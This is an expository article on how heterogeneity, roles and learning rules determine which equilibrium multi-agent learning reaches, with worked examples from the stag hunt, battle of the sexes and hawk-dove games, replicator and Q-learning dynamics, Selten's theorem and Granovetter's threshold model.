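# How differences between agents change which equilibrium multi-agent learning reaches

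## What does it mean for learning agents to select an equilibrium?

Game theory is the study of situations in which an agent's payoff depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. The agents may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. A game specifies the agents, the actions available to each, and each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination in which no agent can increase its payoff by changing only its own action. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the problem of equilibrium selection is to predict which one the agents will reach.

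Game theorists first posed the problem of equilibrium selection for rational players who know the whole game and reason their way to an answer. In research on multi-agent learning, agents try actions, collect rewards and adjust, and an equilibrium is a point where the adjusting can stop. These agents need not know that they are in a game. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, modelled agents that respond only to their own rewards, and found that the equations of a game still described the group's behaviour. No agent picks the equilibrium, so "selecting" is a loose term. The outcome results from the agents' combined adjustments, and it can depend on where they begin, how they adjust and how they differ.

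### Two small games

Two games show most of what can happen. Their payoffs come from *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025). In each matrix below, one agent chooses the row and the other chooses the column. The first number in a cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Each hunter independently decides whether to join the others in hunting a stag, which takes cooperation, or to hunt hares alone.

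| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each agent's action is a best reply to the others'. It is strict if any agent that deviated alone would lower its own payoff. Both matching outcomes here are strict equilibria. A hunter who switches alone drops from 10 to 8 if both were hunting stag, and from 5 to 1 if both were hunting hare. A coordination game is a game like this one, with two or more strict equilibria in which each agent does best by matching the others.

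Now put a large population in place of the two hunters, let each agent meet a random partner, and let $p$ be the share that hunts stag. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{stag: } 10p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 9p, \qquad \text{hare: } 8p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 3p.$$

Stag has the higher payoff when $6p > 4$, meaning more than 2/3 of the others hunt stag. At exactly 2/3, both actions have a payoff of 7 and nobody has a reason to change. This is also an equilibrium, called mixed because both actions are in use. It is fragile, because a shift of even one percentage point toward either action makes that action the better choice.

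In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Each chooses football (F) or ballet (B).

| | F | B |
|---|---|---|
| **F** | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

Here the agents have different roles, meaning positions in the game with their own actions or payoffs. The row role prefers to meet at F and the column role prefers B. Let $x$ be the share of the row population that chooses F and $y$ the share of the column population that does. For a row agent, the expected payoff is $10y$ from F and $5(1-y)$ from B, so F is better when $y > 1/3$. For a column agent, it is $5x$ from F and $10(1-x)$ from B, so F is better only when $x > 2/3$. Each side therefore does better at its preferred place whenever more than a third of the other side goes there. The two strict equilibria are everyone at F and everyone at B. There is also a mixed equilibrium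 at $x = 2/3$, $y = 1/3$, where every agent's expected payoff is only 3⅓, less than the 5 that the less favoured side gets at either strict equilibrium.

### The better outcome and the safer one

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibria do. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which both hunters hunt stag, and each gets 10 instead of 5. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, report that many game theorists regard the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the natural one for players to coordinate on. The supporting argument is that players would agree on it if they could communicate, and since they know this, they can reach it without communicating. Van Damme and Carlsson were not persuaded, because they thought this comes close to assuming that the group is rational as a group, when the question was what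 each member has reason to do.

They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is an equilibrium for both of you to accept, and it is the one that pays. But accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept, and many people would hesitate.

Risk dominance puts that hesitation into a formula. For each equilibrium, the formula multiplies the losses the two players would each incur by deviating alone. In a two-player, two-action coordination game, the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The losses are 2 and 2 at stag, with product 4, and 4 and 4 at hare, with product 16. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, while stag is payoff-dominant, so the two criteria select different equilibria. As Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) explain in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent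 Learning*, the risk-dominant action in a symmetric game is the better one for a player who has no idea what the other will do and assigns even odds to the two actions. At even odds, the expected payoff is 5.5 for stag and 6.5 for hare.

Both equilibria are strict, so the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium rule out neither. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games, vol 1*, Harsanyi and Selten wanted a single solution for every game. They used both criteria and ranked payoff dominance first, though van Damme and Carlsson remark that Harsanyi and Selten knew how questionable its justification was. With more than two players, the notion of risk becomes ambiguous, and van Damme and Carlsson found that different ways of measuring it generally give different results.

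In the battle of the sexes, neither criterion selects an equilibrium. No equilibrium is better for both roles, and the product of the deviation losses is 50 at each (10 times 5, and 5 times 10). The payoffs alone therefore give no reason to favour F over B. If a population settles on one of them, the cause is the starting point, chance, or some difference between the two sides other than their payoffs.

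### Three formulas for learning

A learning model specifies how players' behaviour changes, rather than what they ought to choose. Its state, called the population state, is the share of each population that uses each action at a given moment. The learning trajectory is the path this state follows.

One widely used rule comes from biology. Under replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

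$$\dot x_i = x_i\,\big[u_i(x) - \bar u(x)\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the share using action $i$, $\dot x_i$ is its rate of change, $u_i(x)$ is what the action currently earns, and $\bar u(x)$ is the average payoff. In the stag hunt, with $x$ as the share hunting stag, the formula becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(6x-4).$$

The last factor is the payoff advantage of stag, which is positive when the stag share is above 2/3 and negative when it is below. The share initially rises at a rate of 0.042 per unit of time if it starts at 70%, and falls at a rate of 0.096 if it starts at 60%.

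Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, write that the equation assumes an infinite population in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else and no mutations occur. Without mutations, an action that nobody uses never appears. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, adds that the equation assumes homogeneous agents, and objects that learning agents do not reproduce, so results about reproduction may not carry over directly.

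A result by Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, partly answers Vidal's objection. They gave conditions under which a single agent that learns by reinforcement, repeating actions that were rewarded, follows the replicator equation once its learning steps become very small. The population shares in the equation then become the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, as *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) states explicitly. The same equation can therefore describe a species, a crowd or a pair of programs. However, this equivalence depends on the steps being small. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared three step-by-step processes (biological selection, imitation and a standard online learning algorithm) that all have the replicator equation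 as their limit, and showed that they can behave very differently even in symmetric games with two actions.

Replicator dynamics has no room for experiment or error. Logit choice does. It is a noisy decision rule that picks each action with probability

$$x_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the exploration rate, which sets how far the agent departs from its best-paying action. Take a hunter who expects half the others to hunt stag, so that hare is ahead by one point. At $T = 0.25$ the hunter picks hare 98% of the time, at $T = 1$ 73% of the time, and at $T = 10$ barely more than half the time. As $T$ goes to zero the agent always takes the better action, and as $T$ grows without limit it ignores payoffs altogether.

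Smooth Q-learning combines the two. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method in which an agent keeps a running score $Q_i$ for each action and, after seeing a reward $r_i$, moves the score part of the way towards it:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r_i - Q_i),$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. The agent then chooses by the logit formula, using its scores in place of payoffs. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive what happens as the time between updates shrinks to nothing. Each score then drifts towards its action's current average reward at a rate proportional to the gap. Since the logit rule ties the logarithm of each choice probability to the corresponding score, the equation for scores can be rewritten as one for probabilities:

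$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big[\big(u_i - \bar u\big) - T\big(\ln x_i - \textstyle\sum_j x_j \ln x_j\big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the replicator term. The second comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. It makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely, with an effect proportional to $T$. When $T$ is zero, the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

Kianercy and Galstyan measure time in units that depend on $\alpha$ and $T$. This causes no problem for a single agent, but two agents with different values of these parameters would have different units of time. Leonardos and Piliouras avoid this by giving each agent $k$ its own constants, $\beta_k$ multiplying the replicator term and $\alpha_k$ multiplying the entropy term. The exploration rate is the ratio $T_k = \alpha_k/\beta_k$, so two agents can explore equally and still learn at different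 speeds. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) also gives every agent its own learning rate and exploration rate.

### Where noisy learners come to rest

An agent that keeps exploring never settles on one action for good, so it cannot come to rest at a strict equilibrium, but it can come to rest near one. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined such a state, the quantal response equilibrium, in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In this equilibrium, each agent responds by a noisy rule to the others' actual choice probabilities. The resting points of smooth Q-learning in which every action keeps some probability are exactly the quantal response equilibria under logit choice. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) states that every game has at least one such equilibrium when exploration rates are positive.

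In the stag hunt with a common exploration rate, finding them means solving

$$6x - 4 = T \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

At $T = 0.5$ there are three solutions, with stag shares of roughly 0.03%, 76.5% and 97.6%. The lowest and highest are the "all hare" and "all stag" equilibria, shifted slightly by exploration. The middle one is the tipping point, which exploration has raised from 66.7%, so more agents must hunt stag before the population moves towards stag. At $T = 1$ only the lowest solution remains, with about 2% hunting stag. Hu and colleagues ran simulations at that exploration rate, with 100 agents in each population, and report a single quantal response equilibrium for the stag hunt but three for the battle of the sexes, so the same amount of noise removes the selection problem only in the stag hunt.

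Counting the resting points doesn't explain how agents reach them, but this is easier to explain because both games are potential games. A potential game has a single function $\varphi$ such that, when one player switches action and the others don't, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in $\varphi$, or a fixed positive multiple of it that may vary from player to player. For the stag hunt, $\varphi$ can be 4 when both hunt hare, 2 when both hunt stag and 0 when they mismatch. If both are hunting stag and one switches to hare, that hunter loses 2, and $\varphi$ falls from 2 to 0. For the battle of the sexes, $\varphi$ can be 10 at each of the two meetings, 5 when each player goes alone to its own favourite place, and 0 when each goes alone to the other's.

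Learning moves uphill on the potential function. When agents explore, the function gains an entropy term for each agent, weighted by that agent's exploration rate. Leonardos and Piliouras used this modified function to prove that smooth Q-learners reach quantal response equilibria in potential games, even when their exploration rates differ. Learning may not reach the function's highest maximum, and that maximum may not be the best outcome for any agent. In the stag hunt, it is the equilibrium where all agents hunt hare, and each earns half of what it could if they all hunted stag.

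### Two senses of "selected"

In the first sense, learning selects an equilibrium if it leads there from where the agents start. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it, and the boundary between two basins is a separatrix. In the stag hunt under replicator dynamics, every mixed start below 2/3 stag leads to hare and every one above it leads to stag, so hare's basin covers two thirds of the possible starting points. Hare is therefore the better guess when nothing is known about the start, but if 80% of the agents are known to start by hunting stag, learning will lead to stag.

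The battle of the sexes needs a map in two dimensions, because the state is a pair of shares. The replicator equations are

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(15y-5), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(15x-10).$$

If $x + y = 1$, then $y(1-y)$ equals $x(1-x)$, the two rates of change cancel, and the sum stays at 1. The line $x + y = 1$ is therefore the separatrix. Starting points above it lead to F and those below it lead to B, so each basin covers half the square. For example, at $x = 0.6$, $y = 0.5$, row agents initially drift towards F because $y$ is above 1/3, while column agents drift towards B because $x$ is below 2/3. Each population is moving towards its own favourite, but because the shares sum to 1.1, the column population eventually reverses and both converge to F. This calculation assumes that both populations learn at the same speed, which the payoff matrix does not guarantee.

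Such maps can depend on the learning rule. In *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, Golman and Page (2009) report that in symmetric games with two actions, the basins are the same under a wide range of rules, including replicator dynamics and always playing the best reply. They also constructed games with three actions in which the basins under those two rules hardly overlap. The stag hunt divides simply at 2/3 in large part because it has only two actions.

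The second sense of selection concerns which equilibrium lasts. Suppose that agents occasionally make mistakes. Over a very long time, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to push the population across the separatrix, and learning will then take it to the other equilibrium. Leaving "all stag" requires a little over a third of the population to err together, while leaving "all hare" requires more than two thirds, which is far less likely. The population therefore spends most of its time at hare wherever it began, and theorists who study rare mistakes call hare stochastically stable.

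The same population can select different equilibria in the two senses. A population that starts at 90% stag selects stag in the first sense and, if mistakes are rare enough, hare in the second. Which sense matters depends on how long the agents interact. If they interact a few hundred times and the jump to hare takes a million rounds on average, the starting point determines which equilibrium they play. A claim that learning "selects the risk-dominant equilibrium" is hard to assess without knowing which sense the author means.

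### How agents can differ

Heterogeneity here means any lasting or initial difference between agents. Each kind enters the formulas at a different place.

| Difference | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | the values $u_i$, and so the thresholds | a hunter who gets 12 from a shared stag needs only 1/2 of the others to hunt stag |
| Role | the number of populations to track | row and column agents in the battle of the sexes |
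| Learning speed | the constant $\beta_k$ that multiplies the replicator term | one population adjusts ten times as fast as the other |
| Decision rule | the form of the equation | some agents imitate, others calculate a best reply |
| Exploration rate | $T_k$ | one agent experiments while its partner plays safe |
| Starting beliefs | the initial state | some hunters expect company and others do not |

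A model with one representative agent of average characteristics can predict the wrong equilibrium, because agents respond to their own circumstances and the average of their responses is generally not the response to the average. Suppose that 70% of hunters believe that 70% of the others will hunt stag, and the remaining 30% of hunters believe that only 30% will. The average belief is 58%, below the threshold of 2/3, so a population of identical hunters with that belief would all hunt hare and go on doing so. In the actual population, the optimists are above the threshold, so they hunt stag, and they make up 70% of the population. Stag then earns 7.3 against 7.1 for hare, and the pessimists join the stag hunt as their beliefs move towards what they observe.

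The error can also run the other way. Suppose 60% of hunters expect 90% of the population to hunt stag, and the rest expect 40%. The average belief is 70%, which is high enough to favor stag. But only the first group hunts stag, and at a 60% share, hunting hare earns 6.8 while hunting stag earns 6.4, so stag hunting collapses.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for large populations whose agents learn from regret, meaning the difference between what an action would have earned and what the agent's own play did earn. In their equation for the population's average regret, the variance of regret among the agents is a separate term, so two populations with the same average but different variances can start to change in different directions. They also prove that under this learning rule the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so agents in the same population end up behaving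 alike. In their battle of the sexes example, the differences were gone by step 14, but the initial distribution of regrets had already determined which of three quantal response equilibria the populations would reach. A model that assumed identical agents from the start would leave out this influence, even though the agents are identical once they reach equilibrium.

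## What changes when agents play different roles?

Learning can gradually erase differences between agents who face the same choice against the same partners, but differences in role are more persistent. A seller never faces the buyer's decision, so nothing pushes the two towards the same behaviour, and a model has to represent them as separate populations. Two populations can reach outcomes that one population cannot, even when both roles have the same actions and the same payoffs.

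The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith used to study animal conflict. Two animals want a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or lose 4 from the fight, so each gets −1 on average. Two doves share the prize.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
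| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the two strict equilibria, one animal plays hawk and the other plays dove. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each plays hawk half the time.

### One population, then two

Suppose first that any animal can meet any other, and let $s$ be the share of hawks. A hawk expects $2-3s$ and a dove expects $1-s$, so hawk is ahead by $1-2s$ and the replicator equation is

$$\dot s = s(1-s)(1-2s).$$

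Hawks increase when they make up less than half the population and decrease when they make up more. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the rates of change, shows how small deviations from a resting point develop. They shrink along directions with negative eigenvalues and grow along directions with positive ones. With one variable, the Jacobian is a single number, $1-6s+6s^2$, which equals −1/2 at $s = 1/2$. The half-and-half mix is therefore stable, and every mixed starting point leads to it.

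Now give the animals fixed roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder, and let owners meet only intruders. Let $x$ be the share of hawks among owners and $y$ the share among intruders. The payoff table stays the same, but each side's incentive now depends on the other side's behaviour:

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2y), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} (1-2x)(1-2y) & -2x(1-x) \\ -2y(1-y) & (1-2x)(1-2y) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

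Its eigenvalues at the mixed point are −1/2 and +1/2. If both populations have slightly too many hawks, the excess dies away, but if one has slightly too many and the other slightly too few, the gap grows. The mixed point is therefore a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along another, and almost every path eventually leaves its neighbourhood.

The change comes from the zeros on the diagonal. In a single population, an extra hawk makes hawk less attractive to everyone, which corrects the deviation. With fixed roles, an extra hawk among owners doesn't change the other owners' payoffs. It makes dove more attractive to intruders, and as more intruders play dove, hawk becomes more attractive to owners. Starting from 51% hawks among owners and 49% among intruders, the populations take about 11 units of time to reach 99% and 1%. The state where all owners are hawks and all intruders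 are doves is stable because both eigenvalues there are −1. The state with the roles reversed is also stable.

Under replicator dynamics, the role that starts with more hawks becomes the hawk role, so the separatrix is the diagonal $x = y$. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, point out that the one-population model is the two-population model confined to that diagonal. They also show that one population still converges to the mix under any learning rule in which the action with the higher payoff always gains share. With two populations under such a rule, if one is above the mixed share of hawks and the other is below it, the first becomes all hawk and the second all dove. If both start on the same side, the result can depend on the rule.

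The change also affects welfare. At the mixed equilibrium, each agent's expected payoff is 1/2. After the roles separate, hawks get 2 and doves get 0, so the average payoff doubles to 1, but half the agents are worse off.

Many groups fall between these two cases. Traders may bargain with both fellow villagers and visitors, and behave the same way with each. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) give meetings between two populations a weight $\kappa$ and meetings within each population a weight $1-\kappa$. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 4, the eigenvalues at the half-and-half mix are −1/2 and $\kappa - 1/2$. The mix is therefore stable when $\kappa$ is below 1/2, and above 1/2 one population comes to play hawk and the other dove. For other payoffs there can be an intermediate range of $\kappa$ in which one population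 becomes all hawk while the other stays mixed. With a prize of 12 and a cost of 18, this range runs from $\kappa = 1/2$ to $\kappa = 2/3$, and at $\kappa = 0.6$ a sixth of the second population plays hawk. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the analysis to all symmetric games with two actions and found ten regions with different sets of stable states.

Fixed roles have a smaller effect on the stag hunt. The stable outcomes are still "all stag" and "all hare", and the mixed equilibrium, with two thirds hunting stag, is unstable in two populations as it is in one. But fixed roles change which starting points lead to each outcome. If $x$ and $y$ are the shares hunting stag in the two roles, the boundary, or separatrix, is the curve $x + y = x^2 + xy + y^2$. A start with 90% in one role and 40% in the other leads to stag, although a single population starting at the same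 average, 65%, would end up hunting hare. About 74% of all possible pairs of starting shares lead to hare, compared with 67% of the starting shares in one population.

### Selten's theorem

The instability of the hawk-dove mix is one case of a general result that doesn't depend on the replicator equation. It concerns the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy such that, once everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers using anything else cannot spread. Write $E(a,b)$ for the expected payoff of strategy $a$ against strategy $b$. Then $z$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $z'$, one of two conditions holds:

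$$E(z,z) > E(z',z), \quad \text{or} \quad E(z,z) = E(z',z) \ \text{ and } \ E(z,z') > E(z',z').$$

The second condition is a tie-breaker: if newcomers do as well against residents as residents do, they must do worse than residents against other newcomers. In one-population hawk-dove, the stability of the half-and-half strategy depends entirely on this tie-breaker, because every strategy has an expected payoff of 1/2 against half-and-half. Against newcomers who play hawk with probability $p$, residents do better than newcomers by $2(\tfrac12 - p)^2$.

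*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988, a reprint of a 1980 paper) proves that an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure when opponents always have different roles. Here a strategy is a plan for both roles, for example "as owner play hawk, as intruder play dove". *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) gives a short proof that a plan is evolutionarily stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

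The harder half of the proof assumes that the equilibrium is not strict, so some other action does just as well for intruders. Newcomers could then use that action as intruders and copy the residents as owners. They would do as well as the residents against resident opponents. They would also do as well against other newcomers, because an intruder always faces an owner, and newcomer owners behave just like resident owners. The tie-breaker therefore does not rule the newcomers out, so the original plan is not evolutionarily stable. A mixed equilibrium always allows such ties, since an agent that mixes must be indifferent among the actions it uses.

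The proof assumes that every contest pairs one agent in each role, that both agents know their own role for certain, and that all agents can choose from the same set of plans. Geritz also gives each agent an even chance of either role, while Selten allows incomplete information about the opponent's role. Neither version assumes a learning rule. If owners sometimes met other owners, newcomers could meet their own kind in the same role, and the tie-breaker could work again. Cressman later proposed a weaker criterion for separate populations, which requires newcomers to do worse in at least one of them. According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), that criterion also admits only strict equilibria.

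Selten's theorem rules out the mixed equilibrium in hawk-dove but leaves two candidates: owners keep their territory, or they surrender it to any intruder. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that follows the second rule. A spider driven from its hole runs into a neighbour's web, and the neighbour leaves for another, setting off a chain of moves. The first rule is far more common in nature, but the payoffs alone don't explain why. A role can settle who yields even if it is only a label, much as a traffic light does. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* formalizes this comparison for roles that don't affect payoffs, showing that the evolutionarily stable outcomes are the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game. In these equilibria, agents act on signals that none of them gains by ignoring.

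When a role does affect payoffs, it can leave only one equilibrium. Suppose one animal is stronger and wins a fight with probability $p$, and that winning is worth 2 and losing is worth −4. As long as $p$ is below 2/3, there is still an equilibrium in which the stronger animal yields to the weaker. Above 2/3, the stronger animal would rather fight a hawk than yield, so only the equilibrium in which the weaker animal yields remains.

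Agents may also have to give up some payoff to learn their role. In a simple model by Geritz, checking one's role and then acting on it is evolutionarily stable if the check reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. The model assumes that an agent is equally likely to be in either role, which Geritz concedes is seldom realistic, because a strong animal usually meets weaker ones.

### Why two-population learning cannot settle on a mix

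A strategy can fail Selten's test and still attract a learning process, so the theorem alone doesn't show where learning ends. For replicator dynamics a separate argument does. Ethan Akin discovered the property behind it, and Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, gave a simpler proof, which takes only a few lines in the hawk-dove game. Replace the two shares by their log-odds,

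$$u = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad v = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

The replicator equations become $\dot u = 1-2y$ and $\dot v = 1-2x$. Since $y$ depends only on $v$, and $x$ only on $u$, neither variable affects its own rate of change. The divergence, which measures how fast a small region of states expands or contracts, is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \dot u}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial \dot v}{\partial v} = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

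By Liouville's theorem, a region of starting points keeps the same area in log-odds coordinates as the dynamics move it. An interior mix therefore cannot attract all nearby states, because a small region around it would have to shrink towards a single point and lose its area. The region can stretch in one direction while it narrows in another, as happens at the hawk-dove saddle. The corners can still attract, because they lie infinitely far away in these coordinates and the region can approach them without losing area.

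In one population, the equation is $\dot u = 1-2s$. Because $s$ rises with $u$, the growth rate of $u$ falls as $u$ rises, so intervals of starting points contract around the mix.

Hofbauer's proof covers any number of actions in each role, with one log-ratio for every action beyond the first. With two actions in each role, an isolated interior equilibrium is either a saddle or a centre, which nearby paths circle forever without approaching. Hofbauer's example of a centre is Richard Dawkins's courtship game, in which males are faithful or philandering and females either insist on a long courtship or do not. Each sex keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour, so the shares of each behaviour cycle. With three actions in each role, Hofbauer found that even points that look like centres to a first approximation are generally unstable.

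Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) state the full result in their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Under two-population replicator dynamics, a resting point is stable and attracts all nearby states if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Learning therefore selects the same states as Selten's criterion. They add that the result also holds for games with more than two players, each in a separate role. If each agent instead alternates between roles, and its choice in one is independent of its choice in the other, the equations are the same except that behavior in each role adapts at a speed proportional to how often agents occupy that role.

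The volume argument assumes continuous time, very large populations, payoffs that come only from the other population, and the replicator rule itself. It still holds when the populations learn at different speeds, since multiplying $\dot u$ by a constant leaves the divergence at zero. It fails when agents explore, because exploration pulls each population's behaviour back towards an even mix. It also fails under Maynard Smith's version of the dynamics, which divides growth rates by average payoffs. Hofbauer notes that areas contract under that version and that the mixed equilibria of constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, attract every mixed starting point. The saddle in hawk-dove is more robust, because under this broader kind of rule the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium are a multiple of those under the replicator rule and so normally keep their opposite signs.

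### Splitting a role game into two simpler games

With three actions in each role, the population state has four independent coordinates, too many to draw. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) shows how to locate the equilibria using two smaller games. Let $A$ be the row role's payoff table and $B$ the column role's. The first smaller game is $A$ played within a single population, and the second is $B$ played the same way after exchanging its rows and columns. If the row strategy $x$ and the column strategy $y$ use the same set of actions, then $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when $y$ is an equilibrium of the first smaller game and $x$ is an equilibrium of the second.

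The strategies are swapped because, in a mixed equilibrium, each side's mix has to make the other side indifferent between its actions. In the battle of the sexes from the previous section, the row role gets 10 for meeting at football and 5 for meeting at ballet. A single population with those payoffs has a mixed equilibrium in which 1/3 choose football, which is the column role's share in the full game. With the column role's payoffs of 5 and 10, the share is 2/3, which is the row role's share in the full game. Both single-population games also have "all football" and "all ballet" as equilibria, and these combine into the full game's two strict equilibria. The condition that both sides use the same actions rules out combining football from one single-population game with ballet from the other.

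Hawk-dove takes another step, because in its strict equilibria the two roles use different actions. Tuyls and colleagues deal with such cases by reordering one side's actions. Let A stand for the action that fits the convention "the owner wins", and B for the one that fits "the intruder wins":

| | A: intruder is dove | B: intruder is hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A: owner is hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B: owner is dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

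When hawk-dove is played between two roles, we can swap the labels "hawk" and "dove" for one of them. Each side then does best by choosing the same label as the other, so the game is a coordination game over who gives way. This relabelling is impossible within a single population, because a label has to mean the same thing for everyone.

The decomposition is less informative about stability. If both halves of a pair are strict equilibria of the small games, the pair is stable under two-population replicator dynamics. No such rule holds for mixed equilibria. With the original labels, the half-and-half mix is stable in both small games, and with the new labels it is unstable in both. In the full game it is a saddle, which neither small game can show by itself. Tuyls and colleagues say that the method identifies equilibria but does not display the dynamics of the asymmetric game. It therefore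 cannot show the basin of attraction of each candidate equilibrium.

### How often roles leave a choice of outcomes

In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) generated games at random to estimate how common these outcomes are, which worked examples do not show. Each population had two actions, and agents interacted with their own population and the others, with equal weight. Song and colleagues drew every payoff independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then kept the payoffs fixed while the populations followed replicator dynamics. They derived many of the probabilities exactly and checked them against a million simulated games for each setting.

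They also examined two-population games in which agents meet only members of the other population, as in the role games above, and two-population games in which agents meet only members of their own. In the table below, a full mix is a state in which every population uses both actions. The last column also counts stable states in which some or all populations use a single action. Its entries for the two game types with restricted meetings follow from counting the possible signs of the payoff differences.

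| Type of game | Full mix exists | Full mix exists and is stable | Two or more stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two populations, all meetings | 21.6% | 5.4% | 34.6% |
| Two populations, only between | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Two populations, only within | 25% | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| Three populations, all meetings | 9.2% | 1.0% | 41.4% |

The zero in the second row follows from the volume-preservation result. A full mix exists in a quarter of those games, and it is equally likely to be a saddle between two stable outcomes or a centre with no stable outcome. In the other three quarters, at least one role has an action that is better whatever the other role does, so learning has only one possible outcome. Pure role games with random payoffs therefore have two stable outcomes to select between only one time in eight. Most of the multiple stable states in the first row depend on agents also meeting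 their own kind.

Adding a third population makes a full mix rarer but multiple stable states more common. Most games still have a single stable state, including 65% of the two-population games with all meetings and 57% of the three-population ones. About 1% of games in each group have no stable state. These counts do not measure basins of attraction, so a game with two stable states may still reach the same one from nearly every starting point.

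The percentages also depend heavily on which quantities are drawn at random. When Song and colleagues drew the coefficients of the replicator equations at random, instead of the payoffs behind them, the share of two-population games with a full mix fell from 21.6% to 8.3%. They present the figures as benchmarks for their assumptions and suggest studying correlated payoffs next. Independent draws make the two roles' interests unrelated, whereas partners in a joint task often gain or lose together. If the two roles in a two-action game always received the same random payoff, cycles would disappear and the share of games with two stable equilibria would rise from one in eight to one in three.

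## How do differences in payoffs within one population move the tipping point?

Agents in the same role can still value the same outcomes differently. In the stag hunt, such differences change the share of others who must hunt stag before an agent does better by joining them. This share is the agent's threshold. Let $a$ and $c$ be an agent's payoffs from stag and hare when its partner hunts stag, and $b$ and $d$ its payoffs from stag and hare when the partner hunts hare. For an agent that gains from matching, the threshold is

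$$\tau = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

The original payoffs give a threshold of 4/(2+4), or 2/3. If an agent always takes whichever action currently has the higher payoff, its payoffs affect its behaviour only through this threshold. A hunter with a threshold above 1 never hunts stag, and one with a threshold below 0 always does.

### A crowd with a hundred thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used thresholds to explain riots, strikes and the spread of innovations. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the population whose thresholds are at or below $x$. If a share $x$ acts in one period, a share $F(x)$ acts in the next. If agents instead reconsider at random moments, and each takes its best reply when it does, the share changes continuously:

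$$\dot x = F(x) - x.$$

Equilibria are the points where $F(x) = x$. The share grows where the curve $F$ lies above the diagonal and shrinks where it lies below. An equilibrium is therefore stable if the curve's slope there is less than 1 and a tipping point if the slope is greater than 1. When all hunters are identical, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at their common threshold.

In Granovetter's best-known example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper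 would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, and Granovetter warns that neither report would be a sound guide to what the people in the crowd were like.

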